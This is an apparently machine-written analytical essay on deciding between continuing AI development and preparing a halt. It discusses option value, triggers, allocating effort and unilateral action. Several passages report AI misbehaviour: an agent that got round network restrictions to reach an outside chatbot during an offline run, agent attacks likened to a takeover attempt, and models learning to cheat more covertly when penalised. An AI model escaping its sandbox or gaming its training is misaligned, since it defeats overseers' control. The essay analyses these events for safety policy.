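None of these measures by itself stops anyone from building a dangerous system, and pessimists can object that this is why so many people accept them. Sceptics will reject a halt because it would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small. If a halt is also the only measure that would work, a government that limits itself to measures both camps accept will rule out the one it needs.

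The director's illustrative numbers show how this could happen. A rule against any plan that loses more than three points if the pessimists are wrong would exclude the switch. If the pessimists were right and the hedged plan's means of halting failed, the best remaining chance of a good outcome would be 7%, compared with 25% under the switch.

A small pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues gives the objection some support. They imagined AI crises involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, and rated the usefulness of 13 government capabilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the decision rules they tried. But when they counted only capabilities that would decisively change the outcome, containing the deployment of AI systems came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising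 institutions qualified in just 4%.

The researchers also looked for capabilities that only the existential scenarios required. All of these involved containing computing, models, deployment or infrastructure. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that had built most of them could still fail. These findings show how a measure can help in nearly every crisis but rarely decide the outcome. They are very tentative, because the researchers did the rating themselves, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list and had at most two ratings for each.

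Robust measures also give a pessimist little reason to stay with the mainline plan. Suppose, for illustration, that independent evaluation and better defences add two percentage points to every plan if the pessimists are right and one if they are wrong. Staying then gives 7% if they are right and 91% if they are wrong, while switching gives 27% and 81%. Both plans improve, so everyone should want the measures. But the gaps between the plans are unchanged, so the break-even credence is still 33% and the director still has to choose between them.

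Some people defend a "no regrets" policy even though it avoids hard choices. Dean Ball, who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that officials need much more confidence in a forecast before they impose real burdens, because laws lock in assumptions that often turn out to be wrong. He opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, partly because models could not yet reason well enough to worry him. After OpenAI released a model that could, he came to support a later bill, SB 53. One reader replied that inaction can also lock in a path. Ball's approach works well when the warning comes early enough to pass a law, but the pessimists doubt that it will come in time.

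A robust action doesn't have to be acceptable to everyone or have no downside. The hedged plan loses three points if the pessimists are wrong, so a convinced sceptic would reject it, but it can still be the best plan for someone who is unsure. Robust decision making also requires analysts to look for the futures in which a plan fails. A set of measures that fails whenever the pessimists are right is not robust, however many people support it. Members of the AI Futures Project take a similar view. They want to cooperate on measures that help whichever camp is right, but when the two kinds of risk conflict, they want governments to remember that AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has faced.

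Pessimists also can't assume that giving up the shared measures would get them a halt. Even MIRI's researchers would start with transparency and build up to a halt. The shared measures could make a halt more likely if independent evaluators help leaders see the danger and verification lets them trust a rival's promise to stop.

The objection is right when the shared measures don't include a working way to halt development, won't be ready in time, use up money and political attention that a halt would need, or make people feel safe enough to continue. It is much weaker when the measures are practical steps towards a halt that governments could and would order. With the same illustrative numbers and her credence of 26%, the director needs to be about 60% confident of that before she prefers the hedged plan to staying. Better tests and stronger computer security won't give her that confidence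 unless someone also has the legal authority to order a halt, a way to check that developers obey, and good reason to expect rival countries to stop too.

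## Deciding whether to wait, and keeping the ability to stop

The director could also stay with the mainline plan for now, watch for signs of danger, and switch if they appear. Whether this is better than deciding today depends on what she can expect to learn and how much a late switch could still achieve.

### Why waiting can be valuable

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the theory of decisions in which one choice cannot be undone and better information is coming, in a 1974 paper about preserving wilderness. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

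Take an invented example. A government can dam a valley for a benefit worth 10. The wild valley will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances, and biologists will find out which next year. On averages alone the government should build, since 10 is more than 8. But if it waits a year and loses 1 in electricity, it can build if the valley proves worthless and leave it alone otherwise. Waiting is then worth

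0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 16 = 12.5,

which is 2.5 more than building at once. Option value is what it is worth to be able to choose later, with more information. Arrow and Fisher showed that it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Henry showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average will make irreversible choices too often.

The theory gives a clear answer about the valley because only the dam is permanent. With AI, both camps warn of permanent harm. Pessimists say that nobody can undo an extinction, so developers should wait until they know more. Opponents of a halt reply that the world might lose its chance to build transformative AI, or end up with a system of surveillance that its rulers never give up. Climate economists face the same difficulty. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but a company that replaces a power plant can't recover the money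 if the replacement proves unnecessary.

The option value of a halt depends on whether people could lift it. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt would last an extremely long time, because people will still want AI later if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to that of a man on fire who refuses to be put out in case he can never get warm again. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that demand may not be enough, because fast progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. Wolajacy thinks a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period of scarce money and slow progress. Earlier AI winters ended, so this argument supports expecting a long delay more than a permanent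 loss. Still, if the delay lasted decades, AI's benefits would come too late for many people now alive.

The director's table shows how much this matters. At a credence of 26%, switching now is worth 65.7 and staying 67.9. Suppose, for illustration, that if the pessimists are wrong, researchers use the halt to establish this half the time, and that a restart then raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 88%. Suppose also that they never declare the danger over when it is real. Switching now is then worth

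0.26 × 25 + 0.74 × (0.5 × 88 + 0.5 × 80) ≈ 68.7,

and beats staying. If an investment slump prevented half of those restarts, the figure would drop to 67.2 and staying would be better again.

### What waiting adds in the example

Now suppose that the halt can't be lifted so easily, and that the director waits for a warning sign instead. These numbers are also illustrative. The sign appears 60% of the time if the pessimists are right and 10% of the time if they are wrong. She switches if she sees it and stays if she doesn't. By then developers will have more chips and stronger models, so a switch gives only a 15% chance of a good outcome in the pessimists' world, instead of 25%. Her chance of a good outcome is

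0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11%

if the pessimists are right, and

0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 90 = 89%

if they are wrong. At a credence of 26%, waiting is worth 0.26 × 11 + 0.74 × 89, or 68.7. That is 0.8 points better than staying whatever happens, and 3 points better than switching now.

The gain comes entirely from the chance that the sign will change what she does. A late switch gains 10 points if the pessimists are right and loses 10 if they are wrong, so it is worth making only if her credence that they are right is above 50%. Seeing the sign would raise that credence from 26% to 68%, so she should switch. If the sign doesn't appear, her credence falls to about 14% and she should stay.

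| Credence that the pessimists are right | Stay | Switch now | Wait for the sign and obey it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 79.0 | 72.9 | 78.9 |
| 26% | 67.9 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 52.5 | 50.0 |

With these numbers, waiting is the best of the three options when her credence is between about 14% and 39%. Below 14% she should ignore the sign, because even after seeing it she would be less than 50% confident. Having the chance to wait raises the credence above which she should switch immediately from 33% to 39%.

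Waiting has an advantage over staying only if a late switch can still do some good. If it achieves no more than staying, obeying the sign makes things worse after a false alarm and no better after a true one. She would then do better to ignore the sign, so waiting is worth 67.9, the same as staying. At a credence of 26%, the sign is worth obeying only if a late switch gives at least a 9.7% chance of a good outcome in the pessimists' world.

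The 15% can also reflect uncertainty about when the sign will come. She would get the same figure if there were an even chance that the sign came early enough for a switch to work as well as it would today, and a switch after a late sign achieved nothing. On that reading, she needs at least a 24% chance that the sign will come in time.

Preparation can improve those odds. If it made a late switch as effective as an early one, waiting would be worth 70.3 points instead of 68.7. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as about 1.6 points to make a late switch that effective, which is the aim of the hedged plan.

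### Whether the evidence will come in time

Geoffrey Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim precision. Several of the most basic disputes about AI are unresolved, and he doesn't expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause development now.

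Главред's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* quotes Irving as saying that he expects the chance to stay between 10% and 90% until humanity has either survived or not. For some years he gave only that range, then decided it was more honest to give the middle. People can usually judge the work of a model less able than they are. Part of his concern is that once models are more able than people, they will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors, and people will find it harder to tell whether that feedback is good.

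Irving's argument is more convincing against waiting for proof than against waiting for a sign, because evidence can be useful without being conclusive. The director's illustrative sign would move her from 26% to 68%, which is still well within Irving's range, but she would change her plan. Irving has less reason to wait because he already thinks the danger is so high. In the table, someone with a credence of 50% should switch now, even though the sign would be just as informative to them. The comparison is rough, since Irving's figure is for extinction and the director's is for the failure of the mainline plan. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving when to slow down, he answered "Now", and said there was no point working out the exact moment because the world was already too close to the danger.

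Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, is more hopeful about what people can learn as AI develops. He argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Progress has come through many versions, so researchers can find a fault in one and fix it in the next. This is a good reason to expect warnings about faults that weaker models already have, but a weaker reason to expect them about faults that appear only once a model can hide them, which worry Yudkowsky most.

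A serious warning may already have come. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the July attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He says the main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, so he expects little time between the warning and the danger. He proposes slowing AI development now, until governments and companies have the security and institutions to slow it more sharply later.

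Christiano also gives a reason to doubt the sign. When developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, so the visible bad behaviour becomes rarer while the danger stays the same. If the director's sign had only a 30% chance of appearing in the pessimists' world, instead of the illustrative 60%, waiting for it would add less than a tenth of a point. Even 60% may be too high, since the concerned forecasters in the adversarial collaboration gave one of their best warning signs only a 25% chance of appearing by 2030.

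A clear sign also has to leave enough time to act. In the AI Futures Project's exercises, shutdowns usually came too late. Someone who starts designing inspections and negotiating with rivals after the sign appears will need far longer than someone who has already done both and only has to give an order.

### Promises to stop and what became of them

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes one way to prepare that order. An if-then commitment is a promise, like those in the companies' safety frameworks, to delay a model if it gains a dangerous ability before its safeguards are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would delay it until the developer could protect it from theft and stop users from misusing it. People who disagree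 about when such a model will exist can still agree on what to do if it does.

A company that makes such a promise gives up little until the condition comes true. This makes companies willing to sign up, but nobody knows whether they will keep the promise until keeping it means giving up a lot.

**Anthropic's unilateral pledge** ended before that point. Its 2023 framework committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026, citing mainly the danger from less careful rivals. It also said that tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model was dangerous or safe. The company had written the conditions for a pause, judged whether they were met, and could change them when the pledge became harder to keep. The argument about rivals may be correct, but Anthropic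 could have foreseen that problem in 2023.

Anthropic next proposed **a collective option**, writing in *When AI builds itself* in June that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company expects that it would do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It asked for the means to pause and did not say when to use them, but Fortune (2026) described the proposal as urging an industry-wide pause. Fortune also noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion.

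Anthropic explains why a system for verifying a pause in AI development is hard to build. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to check that the others had. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Governments have verified arms treaties before, but it took them decades to build the equipment and the trust. Anthropic adds that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but its proposal leaves all three open. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, calls the proposal a promise that Anthropic will never have to keep, because some rival will always refuse. That is likely to be true until someone builds a verification system, which Anthropic has said it will work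 on.

**OpenAI's pauses** show that a leading developer will stop some of its training when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause, which the company announced in August. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company cited the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework.

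This trigger worked partly because OpenAI acted on evidence that Astra *might* have crossed the line, without waiting for certainty. The company also had a recent incident to explain to the public, and the pause was short and needed no one else's agreement. But the same events didn't lead its main rival, Anthropic, to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

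In the same announcement, OpenAI described a rule for individual alerts. If its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, so an unclear alert leads to a pause. The monitoring does add roughly 20% to the computing used by the systems it covers.

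A month later, on September 20, one of the company's agents was doing a search exercise that was supposed to be offline. When its searches failed, it looked for a way around the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. It asked the chatbot a simple question about France, then sent 18 requests for help with its task. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the automatic safety switch did not work, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they took five times as long as it allowed.

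The larger decision that followed was better. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after the incident showed a gap in its network controls. NDTV Profit quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The reason for pausing was hard to dispute because OpenAI had written down the assumption beforehand and the agent had disproved it.

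OpenAI was vaguer about when to restart. It promised to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more testing. But Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes a more general condition, that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and only OpenAI could judge that. The testing did affect how it restarted. The company had left some services connected for purposes such as logging, and its testing agents found holes in almost all of them. It resumed in October with no internet access during frontier training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

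These pauses are weaker evidence about the kind of halt the pessimists want. Engineers could find the hole and close it, and then training could continue. If the problem were that nobody could tell what a model's goals were, engineers would have no such fix, and the pause would have to last as long as the research took.

**Delays fixed in advance** avoid arguments about whether a model is dangerous. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. It also promised that, whatever the tests show, it would wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides which research is exempt from the wait as safety work. The post accepts that the company probably did move the date, since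 it had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A fixed delay is a good way to make time for checking a model, but two weeks is very little time to find a danger that the model is hiding.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop capability research first, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if others don't follow. He argues that persuading companies to promise a pause if others join isn't necessarily easier, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and thinking, which companies rarely do. His proposal also limits what the company can lose, provided it does resume. The main risk is that even a short pause could make the company lose its lead.

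A more drastic way to keep the ability to stop is to build it into the hardware. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal by more than two dozen researchers for a roughly ten-year pause in making chips that can train new frontier models. Factories would instead make chips that can only run existing models. People could keep using AI, and there would be no stockpile of new training chips to use in a race when the pause ended. Governments would still have to deal with existing training chips, and restarting would take longer because factories would have to change what they make. The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI by regulation, so the proposal is still far from usable.

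### Deciding more than necessary

A government can decide to prepare for action and leave the decision to act until later. In 1976 the United States made both decisions at once. That February, an influenza virus from pigs infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole population. Vaccinations began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. In December officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which causes paralysis. Later studies estimated the added risk of the syndrome at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations.

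Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the decision for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), concluded that officials had committed to more than they needed to at the start. The government had to order the vaccine in March because manufacturers needed months to produce it, but it could have waited until autumn to decide whether to vaccinate people. By then it would have known whether the virus had spread. One member of the expert panel, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would change his colleagues' minds about vaccinating everyone. They never settled on an answer, so when months passed without new cases, there was no plan to reconsider.

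Officials had a serious argument against storing the vaccine and waiting. They feared that influenza would spread faster than anyone could distribute the vaccine. Pessimists say much the same about AI. In both cases, whether it makes sense to wait depends on how long the last step takes, whether that is distributing a vaccine or carrying out a halt. For AI, the equivalent of ordering the vaccine is to pass laws that allow a halt, train inspectors and test ways of checking data centres. A government can do all this without committing itself to a halt. But if it would still need two years to carry one out, it is only partly able to stop, and the case for acting early is much stronger.

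### Writing a usable trigger

A trigger is an observation, named in advance, that commits someone to change course. The first test for the director is whether her observation would tell the two worlds apart. At a credence of 26%, with the illustrative gain and loss of 10 points from a late switch, it has to be at least

(10/10) × (0.74/0.26) ≈ 2.8

times as likely if the pessimists are right as if they are wrong. Her example sign passes, since 60% is six times 10%. An AI agent getting onto the internet without permission might have passed a few years ago. It has now happened more than once without a catastrophe, and people in both camps expect it to happen again, so it would no longer change much.

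The trigger should also name a measurement and someone outside the company to make it. If the trigger is "signs of serious misalignment," people will argue about whether it has been met. They would have much less to argue about if it were "two of three named evaluators report that a model concealed a serious breach of its instructions from its developer during ordinary use." The evaluators need access to the models and records before anything goes wrong, so writing the trigger includes arranging that access.

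A commitment to stop should specify a default for when results are unclear. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has one, but Anthropic's old pledge did not cover inconclusive test results. The commitment should set a deadline for deciding and specify what happens if the evaluators disagree or miss it. It should also set a condition for resuming, because otherwise the people who ordered the stop can extend it indefinitely or end it as soon as it becomes expensive.

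Someone should rehearse the response, because a switch that nobody has tried may fail, as OpenAI's did in September. The trigger should also be hard to change under pressure. The foundation could require six months' notice of any change, which would give outsiders time to object and keep the board from dropping the promise just when it applies.

A trigger based on bad behaviour will miss a model that hides it. The director could add a trigger based on a lack of evidence of safety. A hypothetical version might read: "If AI leads more than half of the model research at any leading developer, and two of the three evaluators have not confirmed that the developer can stop that research within an hour, the board will meet within 14 days and move the foundation's money to the campaign for a halt." This trigger would produce more false alarms, because a careless developer could set it off even if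 alignment is easy. But the developer would have to show that it can still stop the research, and the evaluators would not have to catch a model deceiving them.

The director also needs a date for checking whether a late switch would still work. With her illustrative sign and a credence of 26%, following the trigger is no longer worthwhile once a late switch has less than a 9.7% chance of a good outcome in the pessimists' world. If she expects the chance to fall below that level within a year, she has less than a year to choose between staying and switching.

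## Deciding who should switch, and how much of the effort

At the illustrative break-even credence of 33%, a director who gives the pessimists a 26% chance of being right should stay with the mainline plan. That threshold compares everyone staying with everyone leaving, but a shared plan can survive some people leaving. If one alignment researcher leaves an AI company to campaign for a halt, her colleagues continue the plan, whereas a government that orders a halt stops it for everyone under its laws. A researcher, a funder and a government can therefore agree on the 26% estimate and still be right to act differently.

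### Dividing the effort

The 33% threshold for the whole effort doesn't necessarily apply to a small part of it, because the effect usually isn't proportional to the effort. The first few people to design inspections for a halt can do the most useful work, and a company's thousandth alignment researcher probably adds less than its tenth did.

Logarithmic returns are a simple way to model this. They mean that every doubling of the effort behind a plan adds the same amount of value. Suppose a field puts a share s of its effort into the switch and the rest into the mainline plan. Let p be the probability that the pessimists are right, a the difference that effort on the switch makes if they are, and b the difference that effort on the mainline plan makes if they aren't. Leaving out constants, the expected value is

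p × a × ln(s) + (1 − p) × b × ln(1 − s).

A little more effort on the switch gains pa/s per unit, and taking that effort from the mainline plan loses (1 − p)b/(1 − s). The best division makes the gain and the loss equal, because otherwise the field could do better by moving someone. Solving for s gives

s = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The table shows the share for the switch across the director's range of credences. All the numbers are illustrative.

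| Credence that the pessimists are right | Effort matters a quarter as much in their world | Equally in both worlds | Four times as much in their world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 26% | 8% | 26% | 58% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

A field that divides its effort between two plans can adjust the split gradually as its credence in the pessimistic forecast rises, whereas a field that chooses one plan has to move all its effort when the credence crosses a threshold. Dividing the effort therefore leaves a field with less to lose from getting the credence slightly wrong.

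Because the rule gives a share for the whole field, the next person's decision depends on what everyone else is doing as well as on her own credence. To take another invented example, suppose 50 people in a field of 1,000 work towards a halt, and effort matters equally in both worlds. At a credence of 26%, one more person does nearly seven times as much good by switching as by staying on the mainline plan. Even at 13%, she does nearly three times as much. If 400 people already worked towards a halt, then at 26% she would do only about half as much good by switching, so she should stay.

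She also has to consider that others may be making the same calculation. If all 950 people on the mainline plan noticed that the new work was short of staff and moved to it together, nobody would be left on the mainline plan. They could move in stages and check the numbers as they went, or the people whose skills best suit the new work could go first.

A small funder is in much the same position as the researcher, and can reasonably give everything to whichever side is short of money. The director's foundation should divide its money, because it pays for most of the safety work inside AI companies and moving its whole budget would end much of that work. A government can also divide its research budget, but it can't partly order a halt. It could slow development instead, but whether it should order a halt depends on the threshold for the whole plan. At 26%, below the illustrative threshold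 of 33%, it should spend some money on preparing a halt but not order one yet.

The rule leaves out any harm that the switch does if the pessimists are wrong. Suppose that, in that case, each unit of campaigning did as much direct damage as taking the first unit of effort away from the mainline plan. With equal a and b and a credence of 26%, the best share for the switch would fall from 26% to about 16%. These numbers are again illustrative, but they mean that quiet work on verification deserves a larger share than a campaign that turns companies against safety researchers.

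### Planning for the world where work matters

People who work on AI risk sometimes advise one another to plan for the world in which their work can make a difference. The rule partly supports this advice. If effort matters four times as much in the world the pessimists predict, more than half of it should go toward preparing for that world, even though the pessimists are probably wrong.

But the advice can favour either camp. One person may argue that the mainline plan will succeed without extra help if the optimists are right, so *a* is large compared with *b*. Another may think the pessimists' world is nearly hopeless, so *a* is small. For illustration, if someone is 95% sure that the pessimists are right but thinks effort does only a twentieth as much good in the pessimists' world, about half of the effort should go to the mainline plan, in case the pessimists are wrong.

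People may start to believe in the world they have chosen to plan for. Yudkowsky warned against this in an essay of 1 April 2022, which jokingly announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity" but made a serious argument. He imagined someone whose clever scheme works only if a convenient assumption is true, and who decides to assume it because otherwise everyone will die. Yudkowsky replied that people rarely stop at one such assumption. They assume away each new unwelcome fact for the same reason, and soon they are planning for a world that hardly resembles the real one. For example, if a scheme needs four independent assumptions that each have a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is less than 1%.

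He also argued that if humanity survives, it will probably be because of some good surprise that nobody was counting on. People can take advantage of a surprise only if they have kept track of their real situation. Desperate schemes take money and people from sounder work, and often also do damage.

The allocation rule avoids the mistake if people use it honestly, because it weights the pessimists' world by its probability instead of treating it as certain. The value of a also has to include the chance that everything else the work depends on goes right. For example, chip inspections matter mainly if governments agree to a halt. If the chance of that is 10%, someone designing the inspections should count only about a tenth of the good the inspections would do under an agreement.

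Yudkowsky suggested measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds scores one point, however low they are. This can keep a pessimist motivated, and it correctly ranks two plans by their overall chance of survival, because the plan with the higher probability also has the higher odds. But it misleads someone who is unsure which camp is right and scores each camp's world separately. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% in the pessimists' world would then score about the same as raising it from 50% to 67% in the optimists' world, although the first adds 0.1 percentage points and the second adds nearly 17.

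In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but finds his name for it demotivating. He prefers an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a losing player works out which unlikely draws could still win and plays to be ready for them. Ladish recognises that this could encourage the wishful thinking Yudkowsky describes, so he distinguishes a comfortable assumption from a step that any successful plan would need. Someone can work on a necessary step, such as verification for an international halt, while admitting that the other steps will probably fail.

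### Why a field gains from people who disagree

Nobody assigns AI researchers to plans, so the field needs another way to divide them sensibly among the plans. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, studied the same problem in science. He imagined chemists choosing between two methods for finding a molecule's structure. They all agree that one method is more promising, so each of them sensibly uses it. If that method fails and the other would have worked, they never find the structure.

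In one version of Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success with n workers is P × (1 − e^(−kn)). Here P is its chance with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. Out of N chemists, the best number to put on the more promising method is

(kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, the two methods have long-run chances of success of 60% and 20%, and k is 0.2. If everyone uses the better method, the field has a 60% chance of success. If 53 chemists use that method and 47 use the other, the chance rises to 80%. The 47 know that the other method is better, but they add more to the field's chance of success by working on the worse one.

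Kitcher also asked what would happen if the chemists cared only about winning a prize. Everyone on the successful method would have an equal chance of getting it, so some chemists would leave the crowded method for the one with fewer rivals. In the same example, they settle with 75 on one method and 25 on the other, in proportion to the methods' prospects, and the field succeeds almost 80% of the time. That is nearly as often as under a perfect planner, and much more often than if each chemist chose the method with the best prospects.

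Kitcher draws on a distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it. A researcher can think an idea is probably wrong and still be right to work on it. In AI, strong convictions could have the same useful effect as the chemists' ambition. Suppose a fifth of the experts accept the pessimists' argument. If all the experts deferred to one another, they would adopt a credence of 26%, choose the better plan at that credence, and none would work on the switch. If each followed an inside view, a fifth would work on it, which is close to the 26% that the allocation rule recommends when effort matters equally in both worlds. In this invented example, epistemic modesty could improve everyone's forecasts but make the field's division of effort worse. A researcher can avoid the conflict by giving 26% as her honest credence while spending her whole career on the switch.

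The philosopher Kevin Zollman has used the history of stomach ulcers to show how a field can agree too soon. Doctors had suspected since the 19th century that bacteria might cause ulcers. In 1954 a researcher named Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most of the field gave up on the idea. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it decades later and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Each scientist who trusted Palmer's large and careful study behaved reasonably, but the field would have done better if more of them had been slower to trust it.

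In Zollman's 2010 model, scientists test whichever of two methods they think is better and learn from one another's results. They settle on the right method more often if each sees only some of the results, or if they start with very strong opinions, because someone then keeps testing the unpopular method for longer. But a group that has both limited sharing and very strong opinions may never agree. Stubborn people help a field only if they eventually give in to the evidence, so a pessimist who uses this argument to justify working on the switch should be able to name a result that would make them stop.

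The comparison with science has limits. Kitcher's chemists can recognise the right answer once someone finds it, and those who chose the wrong method lose only their time. Researchers may be unable to tell whether an alignment method has worked, and a campaign for a halt can damage the mainline plan. Returns may not be logarithmic either. Kitcher considers methods that achieve little until enough people adopt them, so that no one gains by switching alone, and notes that a laboratory director may solve this problem by moving a whole group at once. Similarly, a lone researcher campaigning for a halt could achieve almost nothing until a funder pays for a team.

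### Steps that bind everyone

Following an inside view makes most sense when other people remain free to do the opposite, and is more dangerous when one person's step commits everybody. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who can each take such a step and all want what is best for everyone. Each judges the step's value independently and sometimes gets it wrong. If the step is harmful, the person who takes it will be whoever most overestimates its value.

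Let q be the chance that any one person wrongly decides to go ahead, and N the number of people who could. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If ten actors each have a 5% chance of making the mistake (again an illustration), the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This assumes their errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed argument, the chance could be much closer to 5%.

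Both pessimists and their opponents can use this argument. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a lethal system safe, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of them would build it. The same problem affects agreements that any one party can block. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. The proposed international halt needs the cooperation of every country able to build frontier AI, so one government that underestimates the danger could ruin it.

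The switches open to a pessimist differ greatly in how far they bind others.

| Step | Whom it commits |
|---|---|
| A researcher changes jobs to work for a halt | Almost nobody else |
| A small funder moves its grants | The people it used to fund, unless another funder steps in |
| The main funder of company safety work moves everything | Much of the field, perhaps for years |
| A company pauses its own training | Its staff and investors, but not its rivals |
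| A government halts development at home | Every developer in the country, and other countries if a less careful rival takes the lead |
| Someone leaks a dangerous model to alarm the public | Everyone, permanently |

For steps near the top of the table, a person can act on an unusual view at little risk to others. Further down, anyone who is alone in favour of a step should treat that as a warning. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their evidence before acting, and demand a larger expected benefit when more people could take the same step. In their example, where four people could act, each should go ahead only if they estimate that the benefit exceeds the harm by at least the typical error in such estimates. If that is too hard to calculate, people can leave the decision to a vote or an existing institution, an approach Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy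 in thought".

Kitcher's chemists do the reverse, holding the same beliefs but acting differently. Both approaches can be right, because a chemist can try one method without making colleagues give up another. A government considering a halt is much closer to the case that worries Bostrom and his co-authors. They point to molecular biologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, where the biologists agreed on safety guidelines.

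*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. The essay warns that a general rule against acting alone would add to the already strong pressure to conform. Bostrom and his co-authors accept much of this, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access probably thought he shouldn't. But they reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that people without that access might have voted for the leak.

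A commenter on the essay also objects that the model assumes everyone acts for the common good. Officials whom the Pentagon Papers would have embarrassed were not impartial judges of whether to release them. Developers with billions of dollars at stake aren't impartial judges of a halt either, so a pessimist need not give them a veto. But the objection is much stronger for dissent that others can ignore or test, as Semmelweis's colleagues could have done, than for an irreversible step whose harm would fall on everyone.

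### A sceptic who wanted to fund the minority

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, had to decide how much support to give a research programme he doubted, MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent design". MIRI's researchers wanted a complete and principled account of how an ideal AI system should reason and make decisions, including how it should handle uncertainty about mathematics and predict the behaviour of systems like itself. They thought developers without such an account would make mistakes that could lead to catastrophe.

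Dewey gave the programme about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He expected early advanced systems to resemble existing machine learning, which this kind of theory had done little to explain. Few AI researchers outside MIRI supported the work. He also thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. His estimate would have been lower if he had not respected MIRI's staff, and he thought it would be wrong to give their view a chance as low as 1%.

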